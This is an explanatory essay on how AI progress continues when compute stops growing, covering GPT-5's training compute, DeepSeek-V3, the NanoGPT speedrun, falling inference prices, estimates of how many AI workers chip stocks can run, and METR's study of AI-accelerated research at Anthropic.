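Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. To continue that pattern, GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. The exact figures are uncertain. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5's compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, or $10^{26}$ FLOP.

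Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example of a developer that spends \$200 million on pretraining and \$2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another \$400 million, while tripling post-training costs another \$4 million.

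OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But each post-training experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model, and OpenAI was short of time, compute and suitable training tasks. It was also under commercial pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. However, tmychow fitted a scaling trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 still did at least as well as the trend would predict for ten times more pretraining compute.

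On the Rosetta Stone scale, OpenAI gained as much from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in under six months as the best models gain in a year on average. At the researchers' estimated average slope, a gain of that size would otherwise take about 30 times as much training compute. But the comparison overstates how much the best available model improved. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, and OpenAI had already released one, o1, before GPT-4.5 came out, so part of the step was the one-time gain from reasoning.

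GPT-4 and GPT-5 make a better pair, because they are 29 months apart. If training compute had grown 5× a year between them, GPT-5 would have used nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4, but it used about 5 times as much. GPT-5's capability was 1.05 units higher. At the average slope, five times the compute accounts for about 0.27 of that, which leaves 0.78 for software, or 0.32 a year. This is close to the researchers' own estimate of software's contribution, but the two aren't independent, because they use the same scale and slope.

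These 29 months come closest to showing what happens when the leading developers' training runs grow slowly. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in this period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs kept growing 5× a year. However, only the final training runs grew slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

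Compute for reinforcement learning also grew quickly, perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that started with post-training at 1% of pretraining compute would use equal compute for both after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the gains that needed little extra compute to last not much more than a year, and forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

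Scores have kept rising since. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a later version of the Rosetta Stone scale with larger units, GPT-5.5 is about 8 points above GPT-5. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI credits its recent gains in pretraining partly to investment in compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast but doesn't confirm it. If the forecast was right, the growth of training runs paused with GPT-5 while developers used up a source of gains that needed less compute.

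### DeepSeek-V3 and the export controls

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. As Josephson points out, Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many.

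Most of that difference probably comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many. If the two developers trained on similar amounts of text, the smaller number of active parameters would account for the entire gap in chip-hours.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The number of operations stays the same, but an H100-class chip does 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and smaller numbers take up less memory and move between chips more quickly. On the same assumption about text, though, DeepSeek got only about as many operations out of each chip-hour as Meta did. Low precision may therefore have made up for the H800's slow connections and the extra communication that mixture-of-experts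 requires, without any further gain.

A standard Transformer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer so that it can compare each new token with them. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing a single compressed list instead and reconstructing what it needs from that. The saving is largest when the model is generating text, so the technique reduced the cost of running DeepSeek-V3 more than the cost of training it.

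The export controls restricted which chips DeepSeek could buy, but they didn't hold its total compute constant or isolate it from better-funded rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Scarcity may push them to try risky approaches that save a lot of compute, while a leading developer with a very expensive training run at stake sticks to proven methods. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers, and most of the major innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

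Trailing developers can also copy the leaders. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 within months, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The leaders read DeepSeek's papers too, so they can copy in turn. Epoch AI thinks distillation from the leaders' models helps trailing developers most, but that it probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

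Estimates of how far these developers trail depend on what they measure. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed by an average of four months in overall benchmark performance since January 2026. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate and the Axios report don't necessarily conflict, because a model can catch up on popular benchmarks and still be behind in a particular skill.

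The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory gets ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and others work out how it did so and close the gap. Four months is a short time for that, since the training run in Epoch AI's example takes three months by itself. Followers must be copying very quickly or making many of the same discoveries independently.

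*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls these gaps backward-looking because they measure how long ago the leaders had the capability a follower has now. They don't show whether the follower could keep improving if the leaders stopped. A steady lag isn't evidence of progress on flat compute either. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a compute gap that has stayed about the same size, which would mean the followers' compute has been growing nearly as fast as the leaders'.

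### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the only one of these cases with truly fixed hardware. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100s until its loss on a sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the architecture, optimiser and code, but not the training text. The fastest run holds the record.

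| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start | Notable changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× | Starting point: Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× | The Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 9× | Extra connections between layers, more efficient attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 15× | Many adjustments to embeddings and attention |
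| About October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | 19× | Small changes, many not published elsewhere |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | A new attention design, stored information about word pairs |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33× | Adjustable gates on attention |

The rapid gains of 2024 came mostly from catching up with existing research. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from existing work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it a further 1.6 times faster. Contestants therefore relied heavily on research by organisations whose own compute was growing.

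Gains per record have since become much smaller. Muon cut the record time by 21%, and a switch to a more efficient attention library cut it by 30%, but no record since January 2025 has improved on the previous one by more than 8%. The Yale students who set the May 2026 record tried dozens of ideas that failed and cut the time by 0.6 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). An AI system from the company Recursive later reportedly reached 77.5 seconds.

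Steps can get smaller without progress getting harder. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then started falling again. In July 2026 METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement since January 2025 had taken about 16 hours of work, and the hours needed showed no clear upward trend while training time halved. In the standard model of research output, this would put $\beta$ near zero, so constant research effort would sustain the same pace.

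METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimate of the hours worked is rough. It interviewed two contestants about six records and had a language model guess the effort behind the rest from their code. The guesses matched the contestants' own figures poorly. The estimate also leaves out work that wasn't for any one record. One contestant reported about 500 hours of such thinking and discussion over a year, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all 82 records.

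From early 2025 to May 2026, the speedrun record improved by about 1.8× a year. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the speedrun as a stand-in for all progress on GPT-2-sized models since 2019, because its starting recipe was close to GPT-2's. That gives about 1.6× a year with the training text held constant, and roughly 2.2× with an uncertain allowance for better text. Almost all of the gain comes from using fewer operations, while faster code contributed only about 1.1× in total.

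Some of this would carry over to larger models. Moonshot and Z.ai used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many of the savings in nanochat came from the speedrun. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's largest model for \$233, compared with \$576 for Karpathy's version. That is about 2.5 times cheaper, whereas at the small size the same recipe was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains in smaller models, and suspects that some tricks work only at one scale. Jordan agrees that some are unlikely to scale, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a commercial one.

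### Experiments per training run

One speedrun contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," which is plausible because a full training run takes only 90 seconds. The two contestants METR interviewed each spent \$3,000 to \$4,000 on chips, enough for several thousand full runs at current speeds. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was worth only about nine times its final training runs, so it had to test most ideas on much smaller models. The speedrun therefore shows that researchers can keep making progress on a fixed set of chips when they can test every idea at full size, which leading developers can't do.

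The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 implies that software made training nearly 7 times more efficient each year, at the average slope. But OpenAI was rapidly increasing its total compute during those years and got the one-time gain from reasoning. A leading developer whose total compute stopped growing would probably improve more slowly. It might still beat the speedrun's rate of 1.8× a year, which doubles effective compute about every 14 months, because it could also improve its data and post-training. However, it could run far fewer full-size experiments, and it would have fewer ideas to borrow if its rivals' compute had stopped growing too.

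## Inference efficiency and the number of AI workers a chip stock can run

A developer whose stock of chips stops growing can still get more work out of it by running its models more efficiently. Inference efficiency is how much output a chip produces per second from a model of a given capability. Doubling it increases total inference as much as doubling the number of chips. The developer can use the extra output to serve more customers, run more AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), or let each model reason for longer. Some of it can also be used for training, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data both require models to generate large amounts of text.

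### How developers make models cheaper to run

A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory every time it produces a token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. For example, a chip that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so if the same chip does $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, its arithmetic units could produce about 14,000 tokens a second. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, also ranks memory bandwidth and capacity above the connections between chips as limits on inference.

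Batching closes much of that gap. The chip produces the next token for many users at once, so it reads the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, the chip in the example produces up to 5,000 tokens a second. Throughput stops rising at about 280 users, when the arithmetic units are fully busy, and often sooner, because each user's conversation also takes up memory.

That memory is the attention cache, the numbers that a Transformer stores for earlier tokens. If the model has 80 layers and each layer stores two lists of 8,192 one-byte numbers per token, a conversation of 262,000 tokens fills about 340 GB, nearly five times the size of the model. Developers shrink the cache by having several attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, share lists. Sharing among groups of eight heads cuts the cache to about 43 GB. DeepSeek's compressed lists also shrink the cache. At most,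 all the heads can share one set of lists, and a model may lose accuracy before it reaches that limit.

Servers can also cache input they have already processed and reuse it. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and the cache saves the server from recomputing it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. With the model set to low reasoning effort, cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. At those prices, a run would cost about 3.4 times as much without caching. Making cached input free would cut the current cost by only about a quarter.

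Lower precision, which DeepSeek used in training, also speeds up inference. Halving the bits per number halves the memory needed and can roughly double the speed of the arithmetic on chips that support it. Precision has the clearest limit of all these methods, since a number can't take up less than one bit. A developer already using 8 bits can halve that at most three more times, and models usually get worse well before reaching one bit.

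Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic needed per token. Ant Group's test model needs about one-seventh as much as the dense model it matched. But the server must still hold all of a model's parameters in memory, and Ant Group's model has nearly three times as many as the dense one. The method therefore works best for developers who can spread a model over many chips and keep them busy with large batches.

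In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to its first disagreement and then adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability $p$ and the small model makes $k$ guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,k+1}}{1-p}$$

With four guesses that are each right 80% of the time, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. Unlimited guesses would raise this to only five. Because the large model also processes guesses that it then rejects, it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per finished token in this example. Speculative decoding therefore helps most when the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, and much less when a large batch already uses that capacity.

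Smaller models offer the most room for further gains. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its active parameters, so distilling it into a smaller model reduces inference compute. Better training methods also let a smaller model reach the same capability. When training compute is split optimally between model size and data, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square root of training compute. If better software cuts the training compute needed for some capability by a factor of 3, the model can have about 1.7 times fewer parameters, and a tenfold cut allows about 3.2 times fewer. A developer can go further by training a small model on more text than is optimal for training, which uses extra training compute to save inference compute.

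This route probably has a limit too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that below some number of parameters a model is too small to be a capable general agent, however its developer distils it. Nobody has measured that minimum size. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If inference efficiency improved 3× a year for five years, it would rise 243-fold. Most of that gain would have to come from smaller models and from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task, because lower precision, batching and speculative decoding couldn't supply it.

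### What prices show

Outside researchers can't see how many tokens a developer's chips produce, so they study prices. The price of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token. The price per token depends on what the chips cost, how many tokens each chip produces and how much profit the seller takes. Better software, better hardware or stronger competition can therefore lower prices.

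The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from \$20 per million tokens in November 2022 to \$0.07 in October 2024, or about 19× a year, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But price per token doesn't account for the number of tokens used, and reasoning models often cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. For each model they took the cheapest provider, since some providers charge extra for speed. They removed free listings, and also price rises that occurred only because cheap providers had stopped offering an old model. Their main analysis kept only models that no earlier model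 had beaten on both price and score. They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2\,t$$

where $i$ is the model, $t$ is time in years and logit is the log-odds of the score. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5× to 10× a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition maths problems. The fall looked similar on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, but with only 21 price points the result was also consistent with no progress. The declines were almost half as fast when the analysis included models that weren't the best value. The rate also varied with the score, from 1.7× a year in the lowest band on GPQA Diamond to 31× in the highest.

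To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attribute the remaining price decline of about 3× a year to algorithms.

That figure may be too high if the hardware adjustment counts only operations per dollar, because it then misses improvements in memory, which matter more for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that between mid-2025 and mid-2026 the world's AI chips gained 4.6× in capacity for running agents but only 2.6× in peak 8-bit compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also say their result is similar to that of a study that found a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency on constant hardware from 2023 to 2025, but that gain is only about 1.8× a year.

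Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer outputs on every task, so Ord expected a lasting cost burden. In an article responding to him, Epoch AI agrees that the first model to do something can be expensive to run, but finds that the cost of matching it soon drops. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about 3×, because GPT-5.2's tokens were roughly three times as expensive. That is equivalent to a fall of about 5× a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5× to 10×.

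*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) uses a larger series, tracking the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. It finds that this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. In the most striking example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that o3 cost 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for \$0.0004 per question, according to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a report on the study in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. That 750-fold fall is far faster than the average. Yeniçağ also reports that the decline slowed from 66% a quarter at the start to 32% after two years, or from about 75× a year to under 5×.

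*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower rate by estimating how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale, whereas most price studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and regressed price on capability for each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×. The decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, while existing models barely got cheaper. The price at constant capability didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

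Zhu's rate depends on how he handles errors in the capability scale, and his alternative estimates range from 1.4× to 2.4× a year. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale show signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of models but slows the estimated decline. The index also uses list prices, so it misses discounts, including those for cached input.

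Zhu finds no established decline in the price per completed task. This doesn't refute Roodman, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. His task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. The two studies therefore don't show how fast the typical task got cheaper, as opposed to a benchmark question answered by the cheapest suitable model.

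| Source | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, citing Stanford | November 2022 to October 2024 | Tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level | About 19× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5× to 10×, about 3× from software |
| Epoch AI | April to December 2025 | FrontierMath at 27% | About 5× |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Five benchmarks at fixed scores | 13× |
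| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens at constant capability, all models | 1.7× (1.1× to 2.4×) |

For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, 3× a year is a better starting point than 13×, because cheaper hardware and thinner margins don't make existing chips produce more. Even 3× is a catch-up rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Developers used much of the efficiency gain to build better models, so the number of top models a chip could run didn't rise nearly as fast as prices fell.

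### From chips to workers

A simple formula converts a stock of chips into a number of AI workers running at the same time:

$$\text{workers} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{tokens per second per worker}}$$

One million chips that each produce 500 tokens a second can run 10 million AI workers at 50 tokens a second each. If better software triples the output of each chip, the same stock can run 30 million. But if each task also needs three times as many tokens, each worker has to produce 150 tokens a second to finish in the same time, and the stock can again run only 10 million.

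Using more tokens per task offsets efficiency gains if the models are thinking for longer about the same task, but not if they are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, draws this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose chips become three times as efficient and models use three times as many tokens per task. If the tasks are the same, the efficiency gain is cancelled. If they are three times larger and would take a person three times as long, the chips do three times as much work with the same number of AI workers. Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks that they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. On that evidence, most of the recent growth in tokens per task reflects larger tasks. The estimate covers only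 tasks near the limit of what the models can do.

The figure of 500 tokens a second also depends on the workload. Agents work with long histories whose attention caches fill a chip's memory, so a chip can run far fewer agents than short chats. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates chips on this kind of work, with 262,000 tokens of stored history and about 1,000 new tokens in each request. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, should run only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300. When Epoch AI tested the index on Kimi K3, the GB300's real output was about half of the modelled figure.

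Published counts of AI workers differ by a factor of hundreds. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027 with the available supply of high-bandwidth memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the results in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* and count each agent as about four full-time employees, because agents can run all 168 hours of the week.

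| Estimate | Chips | Workers running at once | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bye, top models | World supply, 2025 to 2027 | 33 million to 171 million | 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, by hours |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | World supply, 2025 to 2027 | 1.9 billion | 8 billion full-time workers, by hours |
| 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) | World supply | 6.8 million | 68 million to 680 million people, for code and documents |
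| AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* | 6% of one leading company's compute, late 2027 | About 1 million, at 50 times human speed | About 50 million people thinking at human speed |

The choice of model affects the number of AI workers more than any plausible error in the chip count. The same hardware runs 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the top models, so the total means little without specifying how capable the workers must be.

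The estimates also differ in how they define a worker. AI 2027, a forecast scenario, takes human thinking to be about 10 words a second, so the worker in the formula's example, which writes 50 tokens a second, thinks almost four times as fast as a person. 01.me, a personal blog, puts its digital employees' output at 10 to 100 times a person's in code and documents, but gives them no such advantage in ordinary desktop software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. Li and Bye count only hours, and note that the agents can work faster but that the quality of their work varies.

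Earlier counts were smaller because the chip stocks were smaller. *Counting AGIs*, an online essay, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words a second each. It also quotes Amodei's prediction that a developer could run "millions of instances" of a future model on the chips that trained it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

All these figures are upper limits on what the hardware could run, and buyers may not want that much. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the chips served paying customers at current prices, the revenue would be \$2.6 trillion to \$5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about \$1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would have to fall, or much of the capacity would have to go to something other than paid work.

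### Users, experiments and training on the same chips

No developer can give all its chips to AI workers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes developers using the same large fleets for research, training and products. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into roughly 1.7 million chips. At the example's rates, those chips could run 17 million workers if OpenAI used them for nothing else, or 3.4 million if it gave a fifth of them to workers.

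More efficient inference eases this competition. If Anthropic's models had needed a third as much compute for the same demand in the first half of 2026, serving users would have taken 9% of its compute spending instead of 27%, and the compute left for research and training would have risen by about a quarter. But demand doesn't stay the same when AI gets cheaper or better. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a compute shortage if current trends continue, especially for processing the long histories that agents use. Prices for the best models would then rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones.

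Researchers disagree about how much of the world's compute is left for research. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, published in Inference Magazine, predicts that customers will take most of what the cloud companies build, because serving them brings in revenue directly, whereas a developer has to recover the cost of experiments from its profits on inference. It considers it unlikely that a developer would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies of it. Customers may take most of the cloud companies' compute, but Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research and training.

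A developer that stopped buying chips could use each gain in inference efficiency to run more workers or to free chips for other uses. If inference became three times as efficient, OpenAI could run 10 million workers on that fifth of its chips, or keep 3.4 million workers and move about 13% of all its chips to training or experiments. If the workers were AI researchers, they would need some of those chips to test their ideas.

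## AI systems as research labour

A company whose budget stops growing can't keep doubling its research staff, but it could run AI systems as researchers on the chips it already has. More efficient software would let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, and their work would make the software still more efficient. Eth and Davidson call the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed.

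Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In the idea-production model, software efficiency $A$ grows at the rate $g_A = A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of them that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to $A$. Research input $R$ is then proportional to $A$ too, so

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta} = A^{\beta(r-1)}$$

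If the returns to research, $r$, are above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If $r$ is 1, software keeps improving at a steady rate. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows, though more gently than with a constant research input. The table shows the total gain in software efficiency, assuming growth starts at 3× a year and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Research on a fixed stock of chips | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
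|---|---|---|---|
| Constant research input | 2.4× | 7× | 14× |
| AI labour, $r = 0.7$ | 2.8× | 15× | 55× |
| AI labour, $r = 1$ | 3× | 27× | 243× |
| AI labour, $r = 1.2$ | 3.2× | 55× | 2,900× |

AI labour can therefore help a great deal without causing an explosion. With $r$ at 0.7, software improves about four times as much over five years as it would with a constant research input. With $r$ at 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, which only means that the model is no longer realistic by then.

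The table treats labour as the only input to research, but Eth and Davidson note that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and that each new model may take months to train.

Whether AI labour could make progress accelerate on fixed chips depends largely on how much research needs experiments. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.3× a year and its compute spending about 3.7×. If researchers were the only input, software would have had to improve by more than 2.3× a year for $r$ to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute two thirds of the weight in research input. AI labour would then add to only the remaining third, and software would have had to improve by about 30× a year for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. The threshold is the same if better software makes experiments need less compute, because past research input would then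 have grown faster too. Most estimates of software progress lie between 2.3× and 30× a year.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how AI affects research at a leading developer. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw data on training compute and headcount, as well as scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

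METR's main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the study, reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

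METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

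Reasoning models could have a similar effect. Epoch AI finds that two separate lines fit capability trends best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before the first reasoning model. Some of the later speed-up could therefore come from the switch to reasoning models, whether people or AI systems did the research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate, and AI raises its pace by about two thirds. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures give increases of about 20% and 110%.

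METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing and made its usual contribution to both the old pace and the new one. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly 0.3 from software and 0.25 from compute. If that split also applied to Anthropic and compute kept adding 0.25, doubling the total would raise software's contribution to 0.85 a year. Software alone would then be improving models faster than software and compute together did before.

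That doesn't show what AI labour could do on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic was also spending much more on compute. Its spending on training, research and its own use of its models was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Some of that money would have paid for the experiments that AI helped to design, and some for running the AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

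Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could say publicly only that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could help others go faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

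Mowshowitz points out that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of what might limit further progress. METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's compute is also still growing, and experiments might become a limit much sooner for a company whose chip supply had stopped increasing.

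### What agents add to human research

Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. METR wrote that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's staff described early signs that this could change soon.

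AI assistance can replace growth in the number of human researchers only if its benefit keeps increasing. A tool that doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving would raise research input once, by about as much as 10 months of hiring at OpenAI's former pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

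Counts of code suggest a smaller gain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that this means a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

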